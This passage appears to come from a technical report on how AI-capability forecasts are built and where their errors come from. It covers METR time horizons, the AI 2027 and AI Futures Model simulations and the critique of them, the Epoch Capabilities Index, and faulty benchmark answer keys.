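A system at 10% of the sigmoid's ceiling is only 10% below the exponential. At half the ceiling, the exponential is twice as high as the sigmoid. That gap is about the size of the measurement error for one system, and refitting the exponential would hide part of it. Two years after the halfway point, with a doubling time of 4.3 months, the exponential would be 49 times as high as the sigmoid.

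The shape of the growth curve also depends on the scale used to measure capability. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gregory Lewis (2026) points out that if capability is proportional to the time horizon, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than all previous AI progress combined. On a log scale, it was little more than one doubling. "Exponential" therefore describes growth in horizons measured in hours, and a forecaster needs a further argument to apply it to ability in general.

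A stricter test is to hide the later data and predict them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this for eight curves on four measures, including the logarithm of METR's horizons. It fitted each curve to the early results, measured the curve's error on later ones, then added one result to the early set and repeated. The main score was the error over the six months after each cut-off.

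Epoch AI's best forecasts on three measures, including METR's, came from two straight lines, one for reasoning systems and one for the rest. The line for reasoning systems rose two to three times as fast. On each measure alone, though, several accelerating curves did almost as well, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a growth rate. Its ranking of the curves is evidence of past acceleration but not against a future plateau, because it included no saturating curve and allowed its quadratic to bend only upwards.

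Epoch AI and Ge and colleagues both treat reasoning as a separate development that sped up progress, but they differ over what follows. Growth continues along the steeper line if reasoning started a new trend, but levels off if reasoning was a single improvement that runs out. The two possibilities look much the same in the data to the end of 2025.

### Weighting the curves

A forecaster who cannot choose one curve can average over several:

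*p*(date) = Σ *w*<sub>k</sub> *p*<sub>k</sub>(date)

Here *p*<sub>k</sub> is the distribution of dates under curve *k*, and the weights *w*<sub>k</sub> add up to 1. Draper's revised oil forecast used this approach. It reflects more of the uncertainty than a single curve does, but it includes only the curves on the list, and the data do little to determine the weights.

Forecasts from different curves can be combined by weighting each curve in proportion to e<sup>score</sup>, where the score measures its predictive accuracy. A six-point lead then gives odds of about 400 to 1, although a difference that small may depend on a few observations. Another method, stacking, chooses the weights that give the combined forecast the best leave-one-out score. Korenblit's broken line got 64% of the stacking weight against the unbroken one, but that weight is not the probability that the trend broke. When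 two curves predict almost equally well, small changes in the data can change the stacking weights a lot, and the score still measures only how well the curves fill gaps in past data.

Forecasters therefore have to base the probability of a plateau mostly on something other than the curve fits. Alexander prefers a forecast based on causes, such as how fast companies can build data centres. For anyone who distrusts such forecasts, he suggests Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that a trend of unknown cause will last about as long again as it already has. In the version he uses, a trend that has run for *T* years has a chance *s*/(*T* + *s*) of ending within the next *s* years. If the trend is dated from 2019, it has run for seven years, so the chance that it ends within the next two is 2/9, or 22%.

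The result depends on when the trend began. If it began with the first reasoning systems in September 2024, it was about 20 months old when Alexander wrote, and the chance that it would end within two years was about 55%. The rule also doesn't indicate whether progress would then speed up or plateau.

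## AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model: sampled parameters in a chosen structure

The data don't show which growth curve is right, so a forecaster who wants a date has to decide how much weight to give each one. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) did this with numbers. It supplied the central date for AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI overtakes human researchers within a few years. The forecast predicted when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, 30 times as fast. The definition also requires that the company be able to run 30 copies for each of its human engineers on 5% of its computing power.

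### How the simulation works

The simpler of their two models extends METR's time horizons. Each simulation has five steps:

1. Draw values for the uncertain inputs from probability distributions.
2. Choose at random whether future doublings of the time horizon take a constant time, take 10% less time each, or take 10% more.
3. Calculate how long the horizon takes to grow from 15 minutes to the level a superhuman coder needs, then add time for making the system faster and cheaper.
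4. Shorten the result to allow for AI systems speeding up AI research, and for companies having better systems in-house than they have released.
5. Record the date.

Thousands of repetitions give a spread of dates, which Lifland and Jurkovic report as a median and an 80% range.

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes (fixed) | 15 minutes (fixed) |
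| Horizon needed | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | Same |
| Chance of constant, shrinking or lengthening doublings | 45%, 45%, 10% | 50%, 40%, 10% |
| Change per doubling, if not constant | 10% (fixed) | 10% (fixed) |
| Extra time for speed and cost | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | Same |

The horizons are in working time, with 2,000 hours to a year. Most of the ranges describe lognormal distributions, in which the logarithm of the input follows a bell curve. The two ends of an 80% range define such a distribution. Lifland's range for the required horizon, for example, gives a standard deviation of 5.4 doublings.

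The 15-minute horizon comes from METR's measurement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and METR's trends inform the doubling time. Most of the other ranges are judgements, which metrologists call Type B evaluations. Lifland requires a horizon as long as ten years partly because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and the people METR timed were not the best engineers.

The simulation reflects uncertainty about these inputs in the forecast date, and it allows for some structural error by mixing three kinds of growth. It holds fixed the starting horizon, the 10% change and the formula for research speed-ups. It also assumes that a long enough horizon on METR-style tasks implies a superhuman coder, though Lifland's wide range for the required horizon partly makes up for that. Finally, the forecast assumes no catastrophe and no slowdown imposed by governments or companies.

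As in METR's own forecast, an error in the starting horizon has little effect on the forecast date. A twofold error moves the date by about 4.5 months, whereas Lifland's range for the required horizon covers nearly 14 doublings.

### Doublings that shrink by 10%

The fixed 10% matters far more. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all future doublings together take

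*T* (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = *T* / (1 − 0.9) = 10*T*

With *T* at 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, in December 2028. The starting level does not appear in the formula. The first *n* doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>) months, so most of the 45 months pass before the horizon gets very long:

| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Constant (months) | Shrinking (months) | Lengthening (months) |
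|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9.4 | 42 | 28 | 65 |
| 1.5 months | 10.0 | 45 | 29 | 72 |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 | 37 | 168 |
| 1,200 years | 23.2 | 104 | 41 | 365 |
| Infinite | – | Never | 45 | Never |

(These times leave out research speed-ups and the extra time for speed and cost.)

Lifland's range for the required horizon runs from one month to 1,200 years, a factor of 14,400. That uncertainty spreads the date over 62 months if every doubling of the horizon takes the same time, but over only 13 if each doubling is faster than the last. A forecaster who assumes shrinking doubling times could therefore be almost completely unsure how capable a superhuman coder has to be and still get a narrow range of dates.

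The time until the horizon becomes infinite is the first doubling time, *T*, divided by the fraction by which each successive doubling time shrinks. If *T* is 4.5 months, that is 90 months at 5% shrinkage and 30 months at 15%. The simulation varies *T* from 2.5 to 9 months, which at 10% shrinkage moves the result from 25 months to 90.

In a rough calculation with Lifland's inputs, again without speed-ups, the kind of growth accounts for about 40% of the variance in the logarithm of the waiting time, the first doubling time for another 40%, and the required horizon for 20%. Half of the first share comes from the 10% chance that doubling times lengthen, which puts a few dates decades away. The calculation does not cover structures outside the mix, such as a plateau.

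### The second model and the results

Lifland puts more weight on a longer model called benchmarks and gaps. It starts from the date when AI systems match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems. It then adds the time to cross seven gaps between that benchmark and real work, such as handling large codebases or working without automatic feedback. Lifland's median estimate for the feedback gap is 6 months, with a range of 0.8 to 45 months.

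The simulation draws the gaps with a correlation of 0.7, on the reasoning that if one turns out to be hard, the others probably will too. For six equally uncertain gaps, this makes the standard deviation of their sum about twice what it would be if they were independent.

| Model | Lifland's median and 80% range | Jurkovic's |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, April 2025 | August 2027 (October 2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) |
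| Benchmarks and gaps, April 2025 | December 2028 (December 2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) |
| Time horizon, May 2025 | February 2029 (April 2026 to 2052) | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps, May 2025 | March 2030 (February 2026 to 2095) | – |

Three forecasters from the company FutureSearch put their own inputs into the April benchmarks-and-gaps model and got a median of 2032, four or five years later than the other two forecasters got with the same structure. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, an essay explaining FutureSearch's longer forecast, adds that working inside a model makes it hard to consider every factor. Lifland made a similar allowance in April, when his overall median was 2030, later than either of his models gave.

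### A physicist's critique, and the reply

In mid-2025 a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym published a long critique of the forecast and its code. The physicist mainly criticized the shrinking-doubling curve, which had 40–45% of the probability, and pointed out that it reaches infinity whatever the starting horizon. After one reader reset that horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most likely date was still in mid-2026, with a median of 2035. The physicist found little reason to prefer this curve to the many others that grow faster than an exponential.

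The physicist fitted two such curves, each with three constants, to METR's data to show how much the choice of curve matters. Both matched the past data almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

The other objections concerned what the simulation did with its inputs:

- **Research speed-ups.** The model applies these to every kind of growth, so even its "exponential" case accelerates. Run backwards, the speed-up formula has AI research going at about 0.6 times its 2024 pace in 2022 and 1.1 times in 2025. Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools were speeding up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%.
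- **The RE-Bench curve.** Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to RE-Bench scores, with an assumed ceiling of about 2.0, and reported that changing the ceiling made little difference. They had tried only ceilings well above the target score of 1.5. A ceiling of 1.4 would mean that AI systems never reach the target. The simulation did not use the fitted curve anyway, because each forecaster entered a date range by judgement.
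- **The public graph.** A graph that the team had shared as the AI 2027 prediction did not come from the model. Its caption said that each doubling was 15% easier than the last, where the model used 10%.

The physicist did not offer a better forecast, but thought a model with this many uncertain constants was worse than a simple one, given that METR had measured only 11 systems.

Lifland replied, also on behalf of his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo, and the team paid the physicist $500 for finding the mistakes. They apologised for the graph. They dropped one argument for shrinking doubling times, about the falling delay between training a system and releasing it, because it supported the opposite conclusion. They also agreed that the model might be better without its RE-Bench stage. They defended their choice of ceiling, because fitting the curve without fixing the ceiling implied a maximum score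 of about 0.5, when existing reference solutions already scored 1.0.

The forecasters conceded that their choice of function was "fairly arbitrary" and that ideally the model would include uncertainty about it. They still thought shrinking doublings plausible, especially at long horizons, because going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks is probably easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks. They would also give shrinking doublings a lower probability if the starting horizon were far shorter, but the 15-nanosecond test did not lower it. Even without built-in shrinkage, their model gave more than a 10% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

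They did not examine the backwards run of the speed-up formula in detail, because it mostly concerned the original version. They argued more generally that data do not exist for many of the factors that matter, and that a model that uses judgement to set those factors is better than one that leaves them out. This is a fair reason to include a factor, since leaving out research speed-ups amounts to setting them at zero, but it does not justify any particular formula for it. They first wrote in their reply that the critique would not move their median significantly, then later edited it to say that the resulting changes plausibly would.

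### What moved the median in May 2025

Lifland had already revised the model, mostly in response to suggestions from another reader, and he published the effect of each change on the time-horizon version:

| Change | Effect on the median | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Each further advance needs more research effort | 13 months later | Structural |
| Shrinking becomes likelier as horizons grow | 5 months later | Structural |
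| Uncertainty about how much progress comes from software | 3 months later | Parameter |
| A higher central estimate for that share | 1 month earlier | Parameter |
| Uncertainty about the rate of shrinkage | 1 month later | Parameter |
| New schedules for staff and computing power | None | Parameter |

The two structural changes moved the median by 18 months, and the other changes moved it by 3. (These add up to more than the overall shift of 18 months because each figure comes from 5,000 simulations and is imprecise by a month or two.) The new uncertainty about the rate of shrinkage barely affected the median, but that is little evidence about its effect on the tails. All the revisions together roughly doubled the width of the 80% range.

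Lifland later disclosed a mistake in the code for research speed-ups. Suppose AI systems now make research 1.1 times as fast and a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. Halfway there, the speed-up should have been

1 + 0.1 × √(7.5 / 0.1) = 1.87

The code instead calculated 1.1 × √(8.5 / 1.1) = 3.06. This made the median about nine months too early. As with METR's penalty mistake, running more simulations could not have revealed the error.

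### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group replaced both models with a single one, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Its main milestone is an automated coder, which can replace a company's whole coding staff but need not be 30 times as fast. The model still relies on METR's horizons, but ties their growth to computing power, better algorithms and research effort. It allows for slower growth in investment, for AI systems helping with research, and for each doubling getting easier or harder. Some of its inputs come from data, and the rest are intuitive guesses.

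To compare the old and new models, the group ran each with its inputs at their medians and asked for the date of a superhuman coder. The old one gave January 2027 with shrinking doublings and September 2028 with constant ones. The new one gave December 2031, which is 3.25 to 5 years later. The group divided the five-year difference roughly as follows:

| Source of the change | Years later |
|---|---|
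| Smaller research speed-ups before full automation | 2 |
| Computing power for experiments now limits research | 1 |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 |
| Other revised estimates | 1 |

The first two rows total three years and are mainly structural, although part of the first corrects the coding mistake. The last two rows come from revised inputs. Only 0.6 years, part of the last row, came from AI systems' 80% horizons growing more slowly than the old median inputs had predicted. The group concluded that improvements to the model had changed its views more than new evidence had.

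The five-year correction to the median is large, but it is less than half the width of Lifland's April 2025 range, which ran from October 2025 to 2039. The new median falls within that range, at roughly the 80th percentile of the old forecast. The new model gives only a 9% chance of a superhuman coder before the old median. If the two models get equal weight, and the logarithm of the waiting time from April 2025 follows a bell curve, the difference between the models accounts for about 15–20% of the variance and the spread within each model accounts for the rest.

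This does not show that structural error is small. Part of the spread within each model comes from uncertainty about the kind of growth. The same people built both models around METR's time horizons, so comparing the models does not reveal any error they share.

Lifland's overall forecast moved only from 2030 to 2032, less than his model did, because he had already allowed for unknown mistakes. He made a similar allowance in December, moving the new model's median for his main milestone from late 2030 to 2032. His final distribution had a 10th percentile in mid-2027 and a 90th in 2085. Several newspapers reported a bigger change. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post from January 2026, they had compared the old model's most likely year with the new model's median. In a distribution with a long upper tail, the median is later than the most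 likely year, so this comparison would make a forecast look later even if it hadn't changed.

Kokotajlo tested the growth curve with his own inputs, which put the automated coder at about 2029. Switching to a constant doubling time moved it to 2034, and setting that constant to the recent value of about four months brought it back to 2030. The five-year structural change was thus nearly cancelled by a four-year parameter change. The faster growth since 2024 fits either an accelerating curve or a shorter constant doubling time. Kokotajlo leaned towards a third explanation, that companies had rapidly scaled up one kind of training and would soon be unable to continue doing so.

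### The 2026 updates

By April 2026 the dates had moved back towards the present. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. In one year, the group's forecasts had moved later by years, mainly because of modelling, and then earlier by about 18 months.

New measurements explain only part of the second move. The update also revised a judgement about what the milestone requires, cutting the time horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one. That cut removes about 1.6 doublings, which at four months per doubling brings the date forward by about six months, or a third of an 18-month shift. The effect is smaller if each doubling takes less time than the last.

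No measurement determines the required horizon. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argued that a software engineer might spend only ten years of a career on actual engineering, so a system reliable on ten-year tasks would already be superhuman. Other settings of the model have put the requirement at 125 years, the threshold Moss used. Raising the requirement from one year to 125 adds about seven doublings, or more than two years at a constant four months per doubling.

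*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, moved the dates only slightly earlier. It reduced the model's dependence on time horizons by adding two other ways to set the threshold, one based on how much AI speeds up coding and one on AI revenue. Each forecaster chooses how to weight the three. The group said it felt somewhat more confident as a result.

### A simpler model, and whether the inputs dominate

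The opposing view is that most of the uncertainty lies in a few inputs, whatever the model's structure. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives the best evidence for it. One of the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters sets how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last, and changing it alone can move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

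This is again the question of whether doublings shrink, but the simulation can now vary a number that the original AI 2027 model fixed. The 21-year range therefore counts as parameter error here, though it would have been structural error in the original model. The 2049 date comes from setting the parameter to 1, which makes every doubling equally hard. Kokotajlo's switch to constant doublings gave 2034, so this parameter's effect probably depends heavily on others, such as the required horizon. Changing one input at a time would not reveal that interaction.

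METR's alternative has eight parameters. METR favors a simple model because complex models, though they can be more accurate, are also more sensitive to their assumptions, easier to overfit and harder to understand. The model's central estimate for 99% automation of AI research is about 2032, close to the December model's date for a superhuman coder, though the milestones differ. Fewer parameters do not make a forecast more certain. One reader thought the model assigned an implausibly high probability to 99% automation before 2040, and the model's author agreed that a considered forecast should cover a wider range of dates.

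The same discussion produced an argument against the 2049 date that doesn't require choosing a growth curve for time horizons. Suppose AI systems at the start of 2026 were equivalent to having 1.6 times as many engineers. On a simple assumption, they were doing 37.5% of the work (1 − 1/1.6). Suppose also that their share was at most 20% a year earlier, and that it follows an S-shaped curve as horizons grow eightfold a year. The share then reaches 95% at a horizon of 14 years rather than 125.

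The 1.6 on the group's website was out of date, and the correct estimate was 1.8. Repeating the calculation with 1.8 gives a horizon of about 1.1 years, so raising this one input by an eighth cuts the answer by a factor of 13. This sensitivity supports the reply to the argument, which was that there is too little evidence about AI's present effect on coding to say what trend it follows.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent groups test the core assumptions of influential forecasting models, publish sensitivity analyses and compare predictions with outcomes, but they do not say which kind of error dominates. They also report that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. In surveys, rewording a question about the same milestone can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, so the stated range for an input based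 on judgement may not cover this error.

Although Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model and data, their medians were still about two years apart in April 2026. Some of the gap comes from their inputs, but a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog attributes the biggest difference in their overall views of the automated coder to intuition. When Kokotajlo extrapolates recent progress in coding agents, 2027 or 2028 feels right to him, while Lifland feels that is too soon.

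## Indices that combine many benchmarks

METR's forecast, Moss's curves and the AI Futures Model all depend on one organisation's tasks, whereas the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, draws on dozens of benchmarks. Each benchmark covers only a few years of progress before it saturates. The index joins benchmarks into a longer series through AI systems tested on more than one of them, so its trend depends on how well those shared systems link the benchmarks.

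### One scale for systems and tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method and fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks. The expected score of system *m* on benchmark *b* follows the curve from item response theory that Moss used, applied to average scores instead of single questions:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*<sub>b</sub>(*C*<sub>m</sub> − *D*<sub>b</sub>)))

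Here *C*<sub>m</sub> is the system's capability, *D*<sub>b</sub> is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α*<sub>b</sub> is its slope. A system scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. The slope determines how wide a range of systems the benchmark can separate. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally difficult but have different slopes. To go from 20% to 80%, a system needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

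Average scores are available for many more benchmarks than question-level results are. But if an index uses average scores, splitting one benchmark into two would double its influence on the results.

Ho and colleagues chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on large values. They did not use release dates or computing power, so the fit does not depend on an assumed trend over time.

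Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them and halving every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the 20-point gap between them is a convention. Epoch AI advises readers to compare rates of progress with one another and ignore their absolute size.

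The error bars in the original paper show how far one system's capability must move to raise the total fitting error by 5%. They have no stated probability of containing the true value. Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian model in November 2026, according to its *Our latest work*. The new model estimates all the constants together, along with a noise level for each benchmark, and gives each system a 90% credible interval. The two reference systems have no uncertainty by definition, so every other system's interval describes its position relative to them.

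### A link that rests on two systems

Suppose an old test fixes the scale, with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and only two systems have taken both the old test and a new one (the scores are invented):

| System | Old test | New test | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | 12% | 1.0 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2.0 |
| C | – | 73% | 4.0 |

The capabilities of A and B are the log-odds of their old scores, which are ln(0.73/0.27) = 1.0 for A and 2.0 for B. On the new test, their log-odds are −2 and −1. Each unit of capability therefore adds one to the log-odds, so the new test has a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 3. System C has log-odds of +1 on the new test, so its capability is 4.

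If B had scored 85% on the old test, C's estimated capability would fall to 3.2, and if B had scored 91%, it would rise to 4.9. C never took the old test, but its estimate equals three times B's minus twice A's, which triples any error in B's estimate. If the old test has 100 questions, sampling noise in A's and B's scores on it gives C's estimate a standard deviation of 1.0, even if the new scores are exact. On Ho and colleagues' scale, leading systems take almost two years to gain that much.

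A third shared system that scores 95% on the old test and 50% on the new one would cut the standard deviation to 0.65. The improvement is limited because that system nearly saturates the old test, where one more correct answer would raise its estimated capability by 0.23, compared with 0.05 for system A.

The real index has many more links than this. Ho and colleagues left out systems with three or fewer scores, and Epoch AI now requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%. The newest benchmarks are still weakly linked, and Ho and colleagues think the fit probably overstates their difficulty because few systems do well on them. Anthropic's in-house version of the index also has weak links. According to a page of third-party notes titled *Epoch AI*, too few results connect Anthropic's internal tests to the public ones for the two indices' scores to be directly comparable.

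### Costa's audit of the public record

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, measured two real links. Costa had set out to forecast AI milestones from public data, but found that this required strong assumptions and audited the data instead. The record ends on 12 August 2026 and covers 62 AI systems, 12 benchmark versions and 144 dated events, such as releases, results and corrections.

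METR's original and current task suites can be linked through the seven systems that have time horizons on both. In Costa's fit, one doubling on the original suite corresponds to 1.21 doublings on the current one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). If that ratio held for the whole trend since 2019, METR's doubling time of 207 days on the original suite would become 172 days on the current one (149 to 203). METR's figure for the current suite is 196 days, so the ratio may not hold for the weakest systems. The fit also treats the original horizons as exact, and noise in them would tend to make the ratio look too small.

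The other link joins the exam MMLU to its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, through six systems. Its slope is 0.98 in log-odds, 1.31 in raw percentages and 1.98 in logarithms of the percentages. A slope of 1 would mean that the new test shifts every score by the same amount. Whether the new test also stretches the scale therefore depends on the analyst's choice of units, which is a structural assumption. MMLU-Pro also changes the questions and answer options, so Costa treats the comparison as a stress test and does not claim the two exams measure the same thing.

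Each link could reliably detect a slope different from 1 only if the difference was at least about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would take roughly 23 to 31 shared systems, given the same noise and spread of scores.

Forecasting capability from training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a system, requires capability and compute figures for the same systems. Costa found estimates of training compute for 43 systems and METR horizons for 26, but only seven systems had both. All 35 open-weight systems have compute estimates but no METR horizon, while 19 of the 27 closed systems, including all those from 2026, have no compute estimate. An analyst who treated the missing values as random would therefore be making an assumption about which companies disclose their computing power.

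METR supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results, or 73%. Costa calculates that the record is only as diverse as one with 1.85 equally represented sources. METR's share may be high partly because each system was counted twice, since 50% and 80% time horizons for 26 systems would account for all 52 results. With one result per system, METR's share would be 58%.

Costa chose the 62 systems largely for the attempted analysis of compute and capability, so these percentages describe only that sample. The audit also does not compare any forecast with what happened later. It gives good reason to distrust forecasts that use training compute to predict time horizons, but forecasts based on release dates, such as METR's, do not need the missing figures. A fault in METR's tasks would affect most of the record, and few independent measurements could reveal it, though METR's large share does not suggest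 that its results are wrong.

### How fast training becomes more efficient

A broader index supplies some of the missing pairs, because many open-weight systems have both known training compute and enough benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues used such systems to estimate algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much less computing power developers need each year to reach the same capability. Their model is

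*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

where *F* is training compute, *k* is the gain in capability from more compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b*/*k*).

They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's LLaMA systems, since the systems within a family share the same algorithms and data and differ in compute. The average *k* was 0.168. Among leading systems *b* rose by 0.297 a year, which gives exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year. The families disagree widely:

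| Family used for *k* | *k* | Yearly efficiency gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× | 2–10× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1–10× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7–50× |

The 1–50× range runs from the lowest end of these intervals to the highest. Most of it is parameter error in *k*, which is hard to estimate from only four systems per family. Errors in *k* have a large effect because it is the divisor inside an exponential. But if *k* really differs between families, a model with a single *k* has the wrong form, and some of the range is structural error.

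Ho and colleagues also tried other methods on their data. Estimating *k* from all systems at once gave 2.7× a year for leading systems, though they expect that method to underestimate progress. Searching for later systems that matched earlier ones with less compute gave a median of about 10×, with individual results from 2× to 400×. A regression on compute and release date gave 20×. The choice of method therefore changes the central estimate by up to a factor of seven, which is less than the uncertainty within the main method.

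Estimates from other groups also differ in what they define as progress. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, put the gain at about 3× a year, based on how well systems from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. An analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, gave 16–60× for how quickly newer systems catch up with an earlier system's benchmark performance, including gains from later stages of training. These are different quantities, so a perfect estimate of *k* would not reconcile them, even though the 1–50× range contains the first result and overlaps the second. Someone forecasting how cheaply a small company could match last year's best system needs the catch-up rate, not an average of it and the other estimates.

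### Why Epoch AI trusts the trend

The trend in capability is much better determined than the trend in efficiency. Ho and colleagues' variations on it happen to test all three kinds of error:

| Version of the trend | Capability units a year | Main kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Leading systems since 2023 | 0.55 (0.45–0.67) | Parameter |
| Random subsets of the benchmarks | 0.54 (0.43–0.64) | Measurement |
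| Earlier systems included | 0.42 (0.37–0.46) | Structural |
| Line with a break in April 2024 | 0.35 before, 0.69 after | Structural |

To interpret the units, they fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and found that one unit of capability corresponds to 5.3 doublings of the horizon. Over three years, the two ends of the main interval differ by 3.5 doublings, and the slopes before and after the break differ by 5.4. Their simple extrapolation gives a time horizon of 17 weeks in October 2028 (95% interval 2.6 to 30 weeks). Their formula gives roughly that result only if a week is 168 hours, so the horizon is about 70 working weeks.

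Epoch AI gives several reasons for trusting the index and the faster growth since 2024. It reports that benchmarks tend to rank systems alike, with a median correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same field and 0.68 across fields. The random subsets show that no small group of benchmarks creates the trend. Changing the benchmark that anchors the scale made little difference to the estimates, and a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the scores about as well as the S-shaped curve.

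Ho and colleagues also checked for bias caused by developers tuning their systems to well-known tests. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks whose results developers publish than on other benchmarks, a difference equivalent to less than three months of progress. A difference that size could easily arise by chance.

Epoch AI found that the index grew 90% faster after April 2024 and that METR's time horizons grew 40% faster after October 2024. When it compared eight growth curves, it found acceleration in both measures and in a separate index of mathematics tests. The conclusion held under four ways of preparing the data, including one that kept only major named releases and another that prevented frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

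These checks are only partly independent, because they share many of the same systems. Newer systems also tend to be better at almost everything, which would produce high correlations between benchmarks even if they measured quite different skills. Ho and colleagues' method for detecting acceleration wrongly detected it in 38% of simulations with steady progress, and the speed-up in the real data was 1.95 times, just below their threshold of 2.

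The WeirdML-based measure in Epoch AI's comparison showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers have recently trained for. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning systems appeared. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically during training. The evidence for faster progress is therefore fairly strong for tasks that can be checked this way and weak for others.

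### Faulty questions

An answer key can pass all of these checks and still be wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that in May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics questions. Human reviewers then went through the whole set. The corrected version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, came out in June. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the set.

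OpenAI found a similar problem in SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 it audited 138 tasks that systems often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The audit also found that leading systems had seen some of the tasks in training, which pushes scores up instead of down.

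Resampling the questions cannot reveal such faults, because about 16% of the questions in each bootstrap sample will also be faulty. Resampling could not reveal METR's penalty mistake either.

The error also grows as systems improve, because a system loses marks only on faulty questions that it would otherwise have got right. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 ECI points and a slope of 0.1, and 16% of its questions reject every correct answer. An analyst who does not know this converts the recorded scores into capabilities with the usual curve:

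| True capability | Questions solved | Recorded score | Estimated capability | Gain since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 12% | 10% | 118 | – |
| 130 | 27% | 23% | 128 | 9.6 |
| 140 | 50% | 42% | 137 | 9.1 |
| 150 | 73% | 61% | 145 | 7.9 |
| 160 | 88% | 74% | 150 | 5.8 |
| 170 | 95% | 80% | 154 | 3.4 |

True capability rises by 10 points at every step, but the estimated gain shrinks to about a third of that, which a forecaster could easily mistake for a plateau. The gain shrinks because the curve tops out at 100%, while the highest achievable score is 84%. An analyst who knew the real maximum could remove the apparent slowdown by rescaling the scores, and Epoch AI's WeirdML measure includes such a correction. For most benchmarks, nobody knows the maximum until someone checks the questions.

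In the full index, sound benchmarks dilute the effect of a faulty one. They dilute it least at the top of the scale, where few benchmarks can still separate the best systems. In a small example from January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two of the roughly 50 problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier. One fault was a grading error. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists five systems that had solved that problem without getting credit, all versions of GPT-5.2 or GPT-5 Pro, which were then among the strongest available.

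Correcting a benchmark can also distort a trend. If an analyst scored new systems on the corrected questions but kept the old scores for earlier systems, a new system with a true capability of 160 would appear almost 10 points better than an equally capable older one. At the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, that is about eight months of false progress. Rescoring the older systems avoids this, and Epoch AI has done so for a selection of notable ones. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar.
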